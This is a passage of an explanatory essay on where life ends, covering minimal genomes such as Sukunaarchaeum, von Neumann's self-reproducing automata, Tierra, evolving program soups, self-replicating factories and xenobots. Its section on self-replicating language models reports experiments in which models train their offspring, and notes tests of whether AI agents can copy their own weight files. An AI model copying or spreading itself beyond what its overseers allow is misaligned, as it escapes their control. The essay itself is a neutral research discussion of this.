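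The biologists John McCutcheon and Nancy Moran estimated that a symbiont's genome could shrink to as few as 93 genes, which would fit in about 70,000 base pairs, according to National Geographic's *And the genomes keep shrinking*. Making even one amino acid takes at least 11 genes, and a host would probably lose a symbiont that gave it nothing.

Mitochondria are well below that limit. They descend from bacteria in the same broad group as *Rickettsia*, but they send out ATP and take in ADP, the reverse of what *Rickettsia* does. A human mitochondrion contains about 1,100 kinds of protein and makes only 13 of them. The rest of the cell makes the others and moves them in. The University of Tsukuba's *栄養もエネルギーも自分でつくらない微生物「スクナ古細菌」を発見* (2026) says that mitochondria and chloroplasts cannot be called independent cells, because they rely on the host even to copy and use their own genes.

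No sharp boundary separates such an organelle from a symbiont. Biologists have often treated importing proteins as the mark of an organelle, but in 2014 Atsushi Nakabachi and colleagues found that aphids send a protein of their own into their symbiotic bacteria.

### A cell known only from its DNA

The Japanese microbiologists Ryo Harada, Takuro Nakayama and colleagues discovered the most extreme known loss of metabolic genes by accident while studying *Citharistes regius*, a single-celled plankton that keeps photosynthetic bacteria in a pouch on its outside. They collected it from surface water off Shimoda, Japan, according to *Microbe Discovered With One of The Smallest Genomes on Record* (Cockerill, 2026).

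Most surveys sequence all the DNA in a water sample together, which makes it hard to tell which cell each piece came from. According to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025), Nakayama's team instead isolated a single *Citharistes* cell under a microscope and sequenced every genome associated with it. Besides DNA from the photosynthetic bacteria, they found a loop of DNA from an archaeon.

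The loop was only 238,000 base pairs long, while the smallest archaeal genome known until then, *Nanoarchaeum equitans*'s, has 490,000. The team suspected that their software had mistaken a fragment for a whole genome, so they tried other sequencing technologies and several assembly programs. Each approach produced the same closed loop, which is good evidence that the genome is complete, because a fragment would normally have loose ends. The team named the microbe *Candidatus* Sukunaarchaeum mirabile, after a tiny Shinto deity. They posted their results in May 2025 and published them in *Current Biology* in October 2026.

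Europa Press' *Descubren un microorganismo con solo 189 genes* (2026) describes a microorganism with 189 protein-coding genes. Most of the genes that researchers could identify are involved in copying DNA, transcribing it into RNA, or using that RNA to build proteins. These genes take up more than half of the genome, according to Quanta Magazine. About a quarter codes for unusually large membrane proteins whose function is unknown.

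Sukunaarchaeum lacks nearly everything that a cell normally uses to get energy and make building blocks. *Carsonella* and the other insect symbionts make amino acids or vitamins, but Sukunaarchaeum has no recognisable genes for making either, or for breaking down sugar. It has 189 protein genes and *Sulcia* has 193, but the two have kept very different sets. *Sulcia* makes amino acids and has lost much of its copying machinery, while Sukunaarchaeum has kept that machinery and apparently makes no amino acids. The number of genes is therefore a poor guide to how an organism depends on its host.

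### What researchers have inferred about Sukunaarchaeum

Nobody has seen Sukunaarchaeum, and its host is unknown. Its DNA was found with a cell of the plankton *Citharistes*, but the archaeon could live on that cell, inside it, or with one of the bacteria in its pouch. Nakayama, Harada and colleagues (2025) also described two bacteria that are probably parasites of *Citharistes*. Most of Sukunaarchaeum's close relatives attach to the outside of other archaea.

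That Sukunaarchaeum is a parasite is also an inference. It lacks metabolic genes, so it has no obvious way to make anything useful for a host. Cockerill adds that the only archaea already known to be parasites use large membrane proteins similar to its own to invade their hosts. This makes parasitism likely, but Sukunaarchaeum could still help its host in some way that does not involve nutrients.

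The lack of metabolism is less certain than the size of the genome. The microbiologist Purificación López-García told Quanta Magazine that some of the unidentified genes could be metabolic genes that have changed too much to be recognised, though she thought this was only a slim possibility. *Supplementary data for "A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core"* (2025) describes how the team tried to reduce the risk of missing such genes. They used the AI program AlphaFold to predict the three-dimensional shape of every protein, because related proteins often keep similar shapes long after their sequences have diverged. But a large part of the genome still matches no known sequence, so it could contain metabolic genes that the team did not recognise.

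Other organisms like Sukunaarchaeum probably exist. Nakayama's team searched DNA data from the world's oceans and found no exact match but many similar sequences. According to Cliffipedia's *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, an encyclopedia entry based on the 2025 preprint, most of these came from samples of particles larger than a *Citharistes* cell, so its relatives probably use other hosts too. The microbiologist Thijs Ettema pointed out that standard methods can discard such tiny genomes as incomplete, so biologists may have missed others.

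The preprint's abstract, quoted in *Candidatus Sukunaarchaeum mirabile is a novel archaeon with an unprecedentedly small genome* (2025), says that the discovery "challenges the functional distinctions between minimal cellular life and viruses". Some news reports even suggested that the microbe was evolving into a virus. According to Cockerill, the published paper drops the comparison. We think that was right, because although some viruses have ten times as much DNA as Sukunaarchaeum, no virus has ribosomes, a difference Nakayama called a "fundamental gap".

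Sukunaarchaeum seems to lack the part of metabolism that captures energy and makes small molecules. But it still builds proteins and copies DNA, which are also part of metabolism, so it is misleading to say that it has no metabolism.

### A minimal cell in a rich broth

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute tested how few genes a cell needs by removing genes in the laboratory. They started with *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats and already has a small genome. Their first attempt to design a minimal genome from existing knowledge did not produce a living cell. They then disrupted genes by inserting DNA at random places, to see which ones a cell could grow without. In 2016 they reported a cell with 473 genes, JCVI-syn3.0. They did not know what 149 of those genes did, so Sukunaarchaeum's unidentified genes may be important too.

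The cells of JCVI-syn3.0 had irregular shapes. Putting 19 genes back produced JCVI-syn3A, which divides more normally. It has about 450 protein-coding genes, more than twice as many as Sukunaarchaeum.

JCVI-syn3A is less dependent than Sukunaarchaeum because it grows in a flask with no other cells. Its broth contains sugar, amino acids, vitamins, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and animal serum, which supplies fats and cholesterol. The cell makes its own ATP from the sugar. It still depends on other organisms, because the serum comes from cattle and people prepare the broth.

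The minimum number of genes an organism needs depends on its environment. JCVI-syn3A would need more genes in a broth with fewer nutrients. Organisms that live inside other cells can survive with fewer genes, because the host cell provides more than any broth does, including ATP and sometimes finished enzymes.

### Does dependence disqualify something from life?

Thorsten Allers, a co-author of the *Current Biology* paper, told Europa Press that the key to defining life is whether something can replicate autonomously. If autonomy means needing no other organism, this standard excludes Sukunaarchaeum, which Allers calls a living cell. López-García suggested that groups of parasitic microbes may contain 25% to 50% of all bacterial species, so it would also exclude a large share of the living world.

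If depending on other organisms disqualified a thing from life, animals would be excluded too. People cannot make nine of the 20 amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. Sukunaarchaeum apparently cannot make any, which is a bigger need of the same sort. Leafhoppers and their bacteria die without each other, so neither would count as alive, although together they feed, grow and reproduce.

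The thought experiment about seeding a sterile planet, which López-García and Moreira used to argue that viruses are not alive, also cannot distinguish viruses from organisms that depend on other life. *Rickettsia*, *Chlamydia* and leafhoppers would die there too.

A better test is whether a parasite depends on others only for materials or also for the machinery that turns materials into parts. Something that needs only materials could in principle grow in a broth that contains any small molecules it might need, including amino acids and ATP, but no enzymes or ribosomes. In 2009 Anders Omsland, Robert Heinzen and colleagues grew *Coxiella burnetii*, the bacterium that causes Q fever, in a broth without host cells. Biologists had thought for decades that it could grow only inside cells, because they had not found the right conditions. In 2012 a similar broth containing ATP kept *Chlamydia*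 making proteins, but the bacteria did not multiply.

A virus would do nothing in such a broth. Akhteruzzaman Molla, Aniko Paul and Eckard Wimmer made infectious poliovirus outside living cells in 1991, but they used an extract of human cells that contained the cells' ribosomes and enzymes. Nobody has tried the test on Sukunaarchaeum. Its genome suggests it might pass if it could absorb everything it needed, although it could fail if one of its unidentified proteins works only by attaching to a host.

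Sukunaarchaeum has no recognisable way to make fats, so it presumably takes them from its host and may use them largely unaltered in its membrane. Autopoiesis, one of the best-known definitions of life, requires a system to produce its own boundary, and it is unclear whether arranging ready-made fats into a membrane is enough. If it is not, Sukunaarchaeum fails that definition even though it has its own ribosomes and appears to be a cell.

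Rosen held that all organisms are closed to efficient causation, which for a cell means making all its own catalysts. Sukunaarchaeum may well meet this condition if amino acids and ATP count as raw materials. *Sulcia* does far more chemistry than Sukunaarchaeum, but it would not meet the condition if it uses enzymes from its leafhopper host. Rosen would then have to deny that *Sulcia* is an organism or treat the leafhopper and its bacteria as a single one.

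Depending on others for machinery is therefore a better reason to doubt that something is an organism than depending on them for materials, but this dependence also comes in degrees. *Rickettsia* makes practically all its own proteins, *Sulcia* probably makes most of them, and a mitochondrion makes about 1%. The ancestors of mitochondria were free-living bacteria that gradually lost their independence as genes disappeared or moved to the nucleus. An organism can therefore become part of another organism by small steps, so organisms and parts of organisms do not differ in kind.

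That series includes no machines, so it does not show that organisms and machines differ only in degree. Sukunaarchaeum does very little for itself, but it apparently still builds its own ribosomes and copying enzymes from supplied materials. Existing machines, including the computers that run AI, depend on people and factories for their working parts as well as their materials.

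## Can computer programs reproduce and evolve as viruses do?

A virus supplies the genetic sequence for its own reproduction, and the host cell does nearly everything else. A program depends on a computer in a similar way, because it is a sequence of instructions that the computer carries out. Some programs copy themselves, and under the right conditions the copies evolve.

### A description used twice

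Most machines make things that are simpler than themselves. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another machine exactly like itself. He imagined it in a reservoir of loose parts, with an instruction that works like a punched tape. The machine has three units:

- The constructor, A, builds whatever machine the instruction describes.
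- The copier, B, duplicates the instruction without carrying it out.
- The controller, C, runs A and then B, puts the new instruction into the new machine and releases it.

Call the three units together D, and let I(X) be the instruction for building some machine X. One cycle of work is then

D + I(X) → D + I(X) + X + I(X)

If the instruction describes D itself, X becomes D:

D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)]

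There are now two complete machines, and each can repeat the cycle. The scheme avoids an infinite regress because I(D) describes only D. A description of the whole machine would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever. The copier supplies the second machine's I(D) by copying the first without interpreting it.

Neither the constructor nor the copier is enough alone. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) explains that a constructor without a copier could build a duplicate of itself, but the duplicate would have no instructions and so could not build another.

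Cells also use their genomes in two ways. Ribosomes and other machinery carry out the instructions in DNA, and separate enzymes copy it. Von Neumann described this logic five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Schrödinger had thought that chromosomes both contained the plan for an organism and carried it out. In a filmed interview for Web of Stories, the biologist Sydney Brenner said that genes contain a description of the means of reproduction, not the means themselves, and that von Neumann had made this distinction clear.

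Von Neumann also argued that a random mutation in I(D) will usually be lethal, because it damages the description of the machinery for reproduction. But suppose the instruction also describes a device F, which the machine builds but does not need for reproduction. If a mutation changes the description of F into that of a different device, the machine can still reproduce, and its descendants will build the new device too. Machines can therefore evolve more easily if part of their description can change without stopping reproduction.

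### Computer viruses

A computer virus is code that inserts copies of itself into other programs and runs when they run. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) checked computer viruses against nine properties of living things and concluded that the viruses were not alive.

Two of Spafford's reasons apply equally to biological viruses. He says that the computer does the reproducing, not the virus, just as the blueprints for a photocopier do not build one. He also denies that computer viruses have a metabolism, because the computer uses the energy and would use as much running a game. Tobacco mosaic virus likewise relies on its host's ribosomes and metabolism.

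A third reason also fails to distinguish computer viruses from biological ones. Spafford observes that someone can take a computer virus apart and reassemble it in working order, which is impossible with an organism. But in 1955 Heinz Fraenkel-Conrat and Robley Williams mixed the separated RNA and protein of tobacco mosaic virus and got infectious particles.

Spafford found a real difference in how computer viruses evolve. Programmers had made all the changes in the computer viruses he knew of. Some viruses altered their own code to avoid detection, but they followed a scheme that a person had devised, and their function stayed the same. Tobacco mosaic virus, by contrast, evolves without a programmer, because errors in copying its RNA produce new variants and natural selection acts on them.

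### Parasites in Tierra

Ordinary machine code evolves poorly because almost any random change stops a program from working. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, tried to avoid this problem by designing a simulated computer, Tierra, with a more forgiving language of only 32 instructions. Programs located code in memory by searching for matching patterns instead of using exact addresses, much as molecules in a cell bind to each other by shape. The simulation was also a safety measure because Tierra programs could not run outside it.

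Ray, an ecologist, wrote one program of 80 instructions that measured its own length, reserved a block of memory, copied itself there and started the copy running. He put it into Tierra, a system with memory for 60,000 instructions. Tierra gave each program turns on the processor, introduced random errors, and removed old or faulty programs when the memory was about 80% full. Programs that left more copies became more common without anyone scoring them.

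In Ray's Tierra, parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. In his example, one mutation changed the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it, so they could use a neighbour's copying routine. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that this was like a virus using a cell's machinery to replicate its genome.

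Parasites in Tierra only partly resemble viruses. They harm their hosts only by competing with them for space and processor time. A cell has a metabolism that a virus lacks, but in Tierra neither the host nor the parasite has one. Both depend on the same simulated processor, and the host's only advantage is a few dozen more instructions.

Tierra supports the argument that parasites will arise in any system of simple replicators. The numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles because parasites failed to reproduce when hosts became scarce. Then some 79-instruction programs evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved that could overcome this resistance. Other programs exploited parasites that used their copying routine by taking over the parasites' processor time and making them copy the exploiting programs, which drove the parasites extinct.

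Parasites could also preserve diversity. Ray turned mutation off and put programs of 20 sizes together, and only the eight smallest sizes survived. When he repeated the experiment with a parasite, 16 sizes survived, including the parasite's.

Evolution sometimes ended in collapse. Two communities died out after their programs had grown to roughly ten times the original length while the mutation rate stayed the same. If a copying error occurs once in every 1,000 instructions, the chance of copying n instructions perfectly is

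0.999ⁿ

which is 92% for an 80-instruction program but only 37% for one with 1,000 instructions. Ray suspected that hardly any of the long programs could still produce offspring like themselves.

### Replicators from random programs

Tierra began with a self-copying program that Ray had written. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether replicators would appear without such a program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random programs, each 64 bytes long, in a very simple language in which only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. The computer repeatedly joined two programs end to end, ran the result and separated them again, without rewarding copying. While running, the programs could rewrite themselves and each other.

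In 40% of the runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. The team detected this by compressing the soup, since many copies of one program compress much better than random bytes. Replicators also arose in versions of the programming language Forth and in code for the Z80, a processor from the 1970s. In the Z80 soup, programs that used the processor's instructions for copying whole blocks of memory often replaced earlier ones that copied themselves a piece at a time.

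Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. Their evidence was that replicators took over about as often without random mutations and were rarely present from the start, since they had taken over only 3 of 1,000 soups after 128 rounds.

A follow-up from the same Google group changes this explanation. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, developed a direct test for replicators that could find the first one even if it never spread. It appeared after about 5 million tested programs in ordinary soups, compared with 29 million when programs were purely random. But when the researchers made half the bytes instructions, random sampling took only 450,000 programs. Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, although a replicator cannot spread without it.

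Chance works here because the shortest replicators are very short. A particular sequence of n bytes appears at a given place in a random program with probability

1 / 256ⁿ

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, and a variant of it. The shortest replicator they could write in the variant was 25 bytes long. The chance that 25 random bytes would match it is about 1 in 10⁶⁰, though other sequences might also replicate. No replicators appeared in either version, even after billions of program runs, but a handwritten one often took over the population. A language can therefore support replicators even if they are unlikely to arise on their own.

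Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat the appearance of self-replicators as the dividing line between "pre-life" and "life". By that standard, viruses and viroids count as life, and so do self-replicating programs only a few bytes long. The appearance of self-replicators does change how a soup of programs behaves, but the standard does not require a replicator to make or maintain any of the machinery that copies it.

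### A language model that trains its own offspring

Programs in Tierra and in the soups can read their own code and copy it directly. A language model normally cannot read its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what it writes. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, therefore used von Neumann's scheme. The model's genome is a text, which its environment, called "the box", uses twice:

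1. The box runs the genome as a program. This program creates a new language model and trains it to recite the genome.
2. The box prompts the new model with the words "Let there be life!" and records what it writes. That text is the genome of the next generation.

The model chooses each character at random, using the probabilities it learned in training, so it occasionally writes a wrong one. These errors are the mutations. A better-trained model makes fewer of them, and the genome specifies the training, so the genome affects its own mutation rate.

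The box corresponds to a virus's host. It runs the code, prompts the model and collects the output, but it does not read the genome or determine what the offspring will be. It also cuts the models off from the internet and from one another's files, so they can pass things on only through the genome.

An AI coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the first genome, which had 1,791 characters. Hintze followed it for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies, or roughly one error per 5,400 characters if errors are independent. All the mutations were lethal, much as von Neumann expected for changes to the machinery of reproduction. When the genome included comments, which the computer ignores, one mutation in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

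### Sixteen generations of selection

To test whether selection could improve such a model, Hintze deliberately started with one that copied itself poorly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome contained 48 short lines that set its size and how it was trained, so mutations there could change how well it copied without breaking the program.

A population of 100 models then competed. Each had the same budget of computation, B. Training used an amount C, and every offspring cost a fixed amount R from what was left, so the number of offspring was

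k = (B − C) / R, rounded down

With B = 40, R = 1 and C = 15.6, the first model had 24 offspring, one or two of which would be exact copies. The box drew the next generation at random from all the offspring, including those that could not reproduce.

The population nearly failed in generations 1 to 3, when only 7 to 12 of the 100 models could reproduce. By generation 16, two mutations had raised exact copying from 5.5% to 92%. Each mutation deleted a line break, which disabled two of the 48 lines. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. All 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both mutations.

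These results depended on how Hintze counted success. In an earlier population, he selected parents by how few resources they used to reproduce, whether or not their offspring worked. One mutant hardly trained its model, so it used very few. It filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17, and because its offspring could not reproduce, the population died out in generation 18.

Hintze also tested whether a model could adapt to a task other than copying. The genome included 64 letters that specified a controller for a simple game of catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Like von Neumann's device F, these letters could change without affecting reproduction. The genome also trained its model to vary them and copy the rest accurately. After 107 steps the controller played perfectly.

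This was closer to breeding than to natural selection, because an outside program scored the offspring and chose among them at each step. The search was no faster than one that mutated the 64 letters without a language model. Parts of the genomes deteriorated if they did not affect selection. In another lineage, a story stored in the comments shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282 and gradually lost its meaning.

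### Why perfect copying stops evolution

A language model that can use a computer's files might reproduce much more simply, by copying the file that holds its weights. Researchers have tested whether AI agents can copy themselves this way. Such copying counts as replication, but the copies do not evolve if they are perfect.

An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 shows why:

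w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · δ)

Here z is an inherited trait, z̄ is its average and Δz̄ is how much the average changes in a generation. The number of copies each individual leaves is w, with average w̄, and δ is the difference between a parent's trait and its offspring's. The covariance term measures selection, and the last term measures changes that occur in transmission. If all the models have the same weights, z does not vary, so the covariance is zero. If copying is also exact, δ is zero and the average cannot change, however many copies there are. A population of several different models could still change as some outcompeted others, but no new variants would appear.

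Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome and mutating them each time they were copied. The models again carried a controller for the block game. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. On average, controllers improved from 50% correct to only 57–60%, and most populations with the highest mutation rate died out as harmful mutations accumulated.

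Twelve of the populations with the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, a two-character change turned the rest of the mutation command into a comment, so the computer ignored it and copied the weights exactly.

Selection favoured exact copying because it gave an immediate advantage, even though it ended any chance of further improvement. The models had 10,761 weights, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of mutating, so only about a third of an ordinary model's children had no mutations. If mutations made 10% of its children unable to reproduce, the ratio of exact copiers to ordinary models would grow by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation, or about 190 over 50 generations.

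Selection also favours accurate copying in organisms, but chemistry always leaves some errors. Programs can in practice be copied perfectly, so selection for accuracy may end evolution among them, which it cannot do among viruses. But Hintze found this in one design with very small models, and does not rule out a design that avoids it.

The conclusion also applies only while the copies stay unchanged. A model could copy its weights and then train the copy further on new text. Hintze did not test this, and suggests calling it "Lamarckian self-modification" rather than Darwinian evolution, after the idea that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. But Price's equation does not depend on where variation comes from. If copies passed on different acquired traits, and those traits affected how many descendants they left, selection would act on them too.

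### A real model teaches its child

The models in these experiments had at most about 1.2 million weights and stored little except their own genomes. Hintze also tried a pretrained model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million weights. What this model had learned would not fit in a genome, so the parent had to pass it on by training its child. The genome made the parent generate a large amount of text, then trained a new model to match the parent's predictions on that text and to output the genome.

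The child learned the genome well. Once it had trained on about a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process, most of its offspring genomes worked and many were exact copies. It learned much less of what its parent knew. Hintze measured this by the share of the parent's margin over guessing that the child recovered on seven benchmarks:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

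After training on 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of the parent's advantage over guessing. For example, if guessing scored 25% on a four-choice test and the parent scored 55%, the child would score 35%. One curve fitted to the results levelled off at about 41% recovery, but a straight line fitted equally well, so it is unclear whether more training would close the gap.

Hintze expects further losses in every generation, because models trained on other models' output tend to lose whatever is rare in it. The experiment measured only one generation of children, although one child's genome was used to train a grandchild. Computing time is another obstacle. Training the child took two to three days on a single chip, and training a population of 100 better-taught children would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card.

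Qwen3-0.6B also could not write a working genome, so Hintze trained it to produce one. The smallest model that wrote its own had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many. No model in the study could both write a replicator and pass on most of its abilities by teaching.

### Are these programs alive in the way viruses are?

Hintze concludes that the evolving models meet a Darwinian definition of life "the way viruses and digital organisms do". The comparison with viruses is a fair one, as the sources of machinery and variation show:

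| Replicator | What it contributes | What its surroundings supply | Source of new variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco mosaic virus | A genetic sequence | Ribosomes, materials and energy | Errors in copying RNA |
| Computer virus | Code that copies itself | A computer and other programs | Programmers |
| Parasite in Tierra | 45 instructions | A host's copying routine and a simulated processor | Random errors |
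| Hintze's evolving models | A genome and the model it trains | The box and the computer under it | Errors in writing out the genome |
| Copied weight file | The weights | A computer and file-copying software | None if copying is exact |

Hintze starts from NASA's definition of life and reasonably drops the word "chemical". The requirement that a living system be "self-sustaining" is harder to drop. Hintze argues that no organism sustains itself entirely, since people need amino acids from food and viruses need a host's whole machinery.

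That reply treats people's need for materials and viruses' need for machinery as the same kind of dependence. Hintze's models also depend on their surroundings for machinery, including the processor and the software that runs and trains them. This makes them similar to viruses, as Hintze says, but it is also the main reason for doubting that viruses are alive. Hintze calls viruses "clearly life forms", while most scientists consider them non-living, so the comparison cannot establish that the models are alive. However, anyone who calls viruses alive because they evolve will find it hard to deny that the models are alive too.

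Hintze's models come close to the mutating computer viruses that Moreira and López-García imagined when they argued against using evolution as a test for life. The experiments show that such programs are possible, but they can't settle whether to accept them as alive or stop defining life by evolution.

Unlike the plant cells that tobacco mosaic virus infects, which already maintained and reproduced themselves before infection, the box exists only because a researcher set it up to run genomes. It is more like the cell extract in which Molla, Paul and Wimmer made poliovirus. People also designed the first genome's task and the rules of competition. The models still evolved in the laboratory, because their mutations were heritable and affected how many working descendants they left, but their dependence on a setup made by people affects how far they could spread outside it.

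Reproduction and evolution therefore do not distinguish organisms from all possible machines. The ability to make their own working parts might still distinguish them, because the genomes in these experiments build new models only as patterns in a computer's memory, and none contains instructions for making a processor.

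## Can machines build and repair themselves without people?

The self-copying programs described so far ran on processors that people had made. To make its own processors, a machine would have to mine and refine raw materials, shape them into parts, assemble the parts and repair the equipment used at each step. No existing machine does all of that, but engineers have designed such machines on paper and built a few that do a small part of the work.

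### How much of itself can a factory make?

Material closure is the share of its own parts that a self-building system can make without outside supply. Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make 96% of its own mass. Each copy of it then needs 4 tonnes of imports. If every factory makes one copy a year, the number of factories doubles annually, and so do the imports:

imports in year n = 4 × 2^(n−1) tonnes

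That is 4 tonnes in the first year and 2,048 tonnes in the tenth. If the supplier can ship only 40 tonnes a year, the doubling ends in the fifth year, and from then on only ten new factories are built each year. If the shipments stop, growth stops, however much ore is available, and the existing factories start to decline because they can't replace imported parts that wear out.

A system with 96% closure is less independent than that figure suggests, because the missing 4% is likely to include the parts that are hardest to make. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study, calls these "vitamin parts" and gives microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples. People depend on vitamin B12 in the same way, since they need it but can't make it themselves.

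NASA also distinguishes energy closure, which means generating enough power for the work, from information closure, which means controlling the work without outside direction. *Are self replicating machines feasible* argues that a self-replicating factory needs nearly 100% of all three kinds of closure and must make its own tools as well as its parts.

### A factory for the Moon

Von Neumann's self-copying machine would have used ready-made parts. The NASA team designed a 100-tonne "seed" to explore whether a factory could start from lunar soil instead. After landing, robots would level the ground, pave a platform 120 metres across and put up a roof of solar cells. Other machines would dig soil, separate it into chemical elements, cast and cut parts, and assemble them. Setting up would take a year. The seed would then make 100 tonnes of its own components each year, so there would be 512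 factories by the tenth year if each factory copied itself.

A sceptic might expect an infinite regress here. The factory needs a machine to make each part, that machine has parts of its own, and those parts may need yet more machines. The NASA team's answer depends on how many new parts each part adds to the list. If the average is r, a list of P parts grows to

P × (1 + r + r² + …) = P / (1 − r)

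as long as r is less than 1. With r = 0.5 the list doubles, and with r = 0.9 it becomes ten times as long. If r is 1 or more, it never ends. The list can end because machines share parts and tools, and one lathe can make components for another lathe.

As evidence that the list ends in practice, the team points out that human industry already makes all its own machines. This is good evidence that closure is possible at some size. But human industry covers the planet and includes people, and the report admits that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

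The team did calculate how much soil the factory would have to process. For each chemical element, the kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of factory are

R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the factory's mass, I is its share of the soil and E is the fraction that the factory manages to extract, which the team took to be 93%. Carbon makes up about 0.01% of lunar soil. If 0.1% of the factory were carbon, it would have to process about 10 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. The element with the highest R determines the total, because the factory can extract the others from the same soil.

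A simplified design with only 18 elements needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory for full closure. A factory that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry needed 2,984 kilograms. But either could reach 90% closure with 14 kilograms or less. The last few per cent required so much more soil that the team thought it might be better to import them from Earth.

These percentages count elements, so they are little help in judging whether the factory could turn its silicon into a working chip. The team called its figures "crude estimates", and nobody has built the factory. Even in the proposal, people supplied the whole first seed and its design. In the less ambitious versions, they would also supply vitamin parts and supervise from Earth. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes starting that way, with about 12 tonnes of equipment landed over 20 years and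 human operators on Earth, and reaching full closure later.

The NASA team found no fundamental or logical obstacle to complete closure. This is evidence against a difference in kind between organisms and all possible machines, but much weaker evidence about how hard such a factory would be to build.

### Robots that absorb other robots

Some machines can now add and replace their own parts if someone else makes the parts. Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025, *Robot metabolism*) built a robot module called the Truss Link, a bar that extends from 28 to 43 centimetres. It has a magnet at each end, two motors, a small controller and batteries.

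In the main experiment, six links crawled together to form a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined. The combined shape crawled off a ledge and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster down a slope. In another test, a robot latched on to a spare link, dropped a dead one and put the spare in its place.

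The robots needed a lot of help from people, who supplied finished modules with charged batteries. Each module contained more than $200 of materials. An operator controlled the links from a keyboard. The researchers also built the terrain to suit the task, with a ledge for the robot to fall from, an obstacle for it to lean on while folding, and a slope for the discarded link to roll down. They adjusted this terrain over 37 attempts at forming a tetrahedron, and the first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

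To see what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues simulated 2,000 runs in which the links moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat shape that comes before the tetrahedron appeared in 44% of the runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that it would have appeared eventually, so the links could "grow" even by moving at random. That may be true, but since it never appeared in 2,000 runs, its chance of appearing in any 20-minute run is probably below about 0.15%.

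Wyder and colleagues define robot metabolism as growth in which a robot uses only its own abilities, or help from robots made of the same components, and takes in only energy and robot parts. This requires much less than biological metabolism, in which an organism makes its parts out of food. A Truss Link robot that swaps a link is more like a patient who receives a transplanted kidney, and its material closure is zero.

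### Xenobots

Robots made of living cells can do more for themselves. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took stem cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis* and left them together in salty water. The cells formed xenobots, balls of about 3,000 cells covered in hairs that beat to make them swim.

The researchers put 12 xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells stuck together and developed over five days into new xenobots, which the researchers moved to a fresh dish with more loose cells. No new xenobots formed in dishes without the original xenobots, so the originals' movement was responsible.

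The process soon stopped. Each generation had fewer and smaller members than the last, and four of five trials produced only one generation of offspring, while the fifth produced two. An AI program then searched in simulation for a better parent shape and found a C, which can scoop up cells like a snowplough. When the researchers sculpted parents into this shape, the process lasted for up to four generations. But the offspring were ordinary balls, so they did not inherit the improvement.

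People supplied the stem cells and clean dishes, and made the transfers between dishes. The xenobots ran on energy stored in the frog's egg and fell apart after 10 to 14 days, when that energy ran out. They gathered cells but did not make them, so as replicators they are close to von Neumann's machine, which builds copies of itself from a reservoir of parts.

According to *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, xenobots, which are made from frog cells, closed their wounds within 15 minutes after researchers cut them halfway through, and none died. They did this without an operator's guidance or spare parts. But the frog cells evolved this ability, so it is weak evidence of what engineers could achieve with other materials.

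It is also unclear whether xenobots are machines. In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, Kriegman calls a xenobot a robot, while his colleague Michael Levin calls it a "proto-organism". If xenobots are machines, then some machines already have a metabolism, though people took it from a frog.

### What keeps an AI system running

Large AI models run on thousands of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, in data centres that need constant power and cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Heat can affect performance even when nothing breaks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a report on AI models from the technology company Meta, says that midday heat made training speed vary by 1–2% over the day.

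The chips and the equipment around them also fail. Training is a good place to measure this, because the GPUs work in step and one failure can stop the whole job. Besides Meta's figures for Llama 3, there are records from a smaller cluster in Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) and an estimate for a larger one from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, most of whom work at Meta. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour:

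| System | GPUs | Failures | GPU-hours per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 training | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 |
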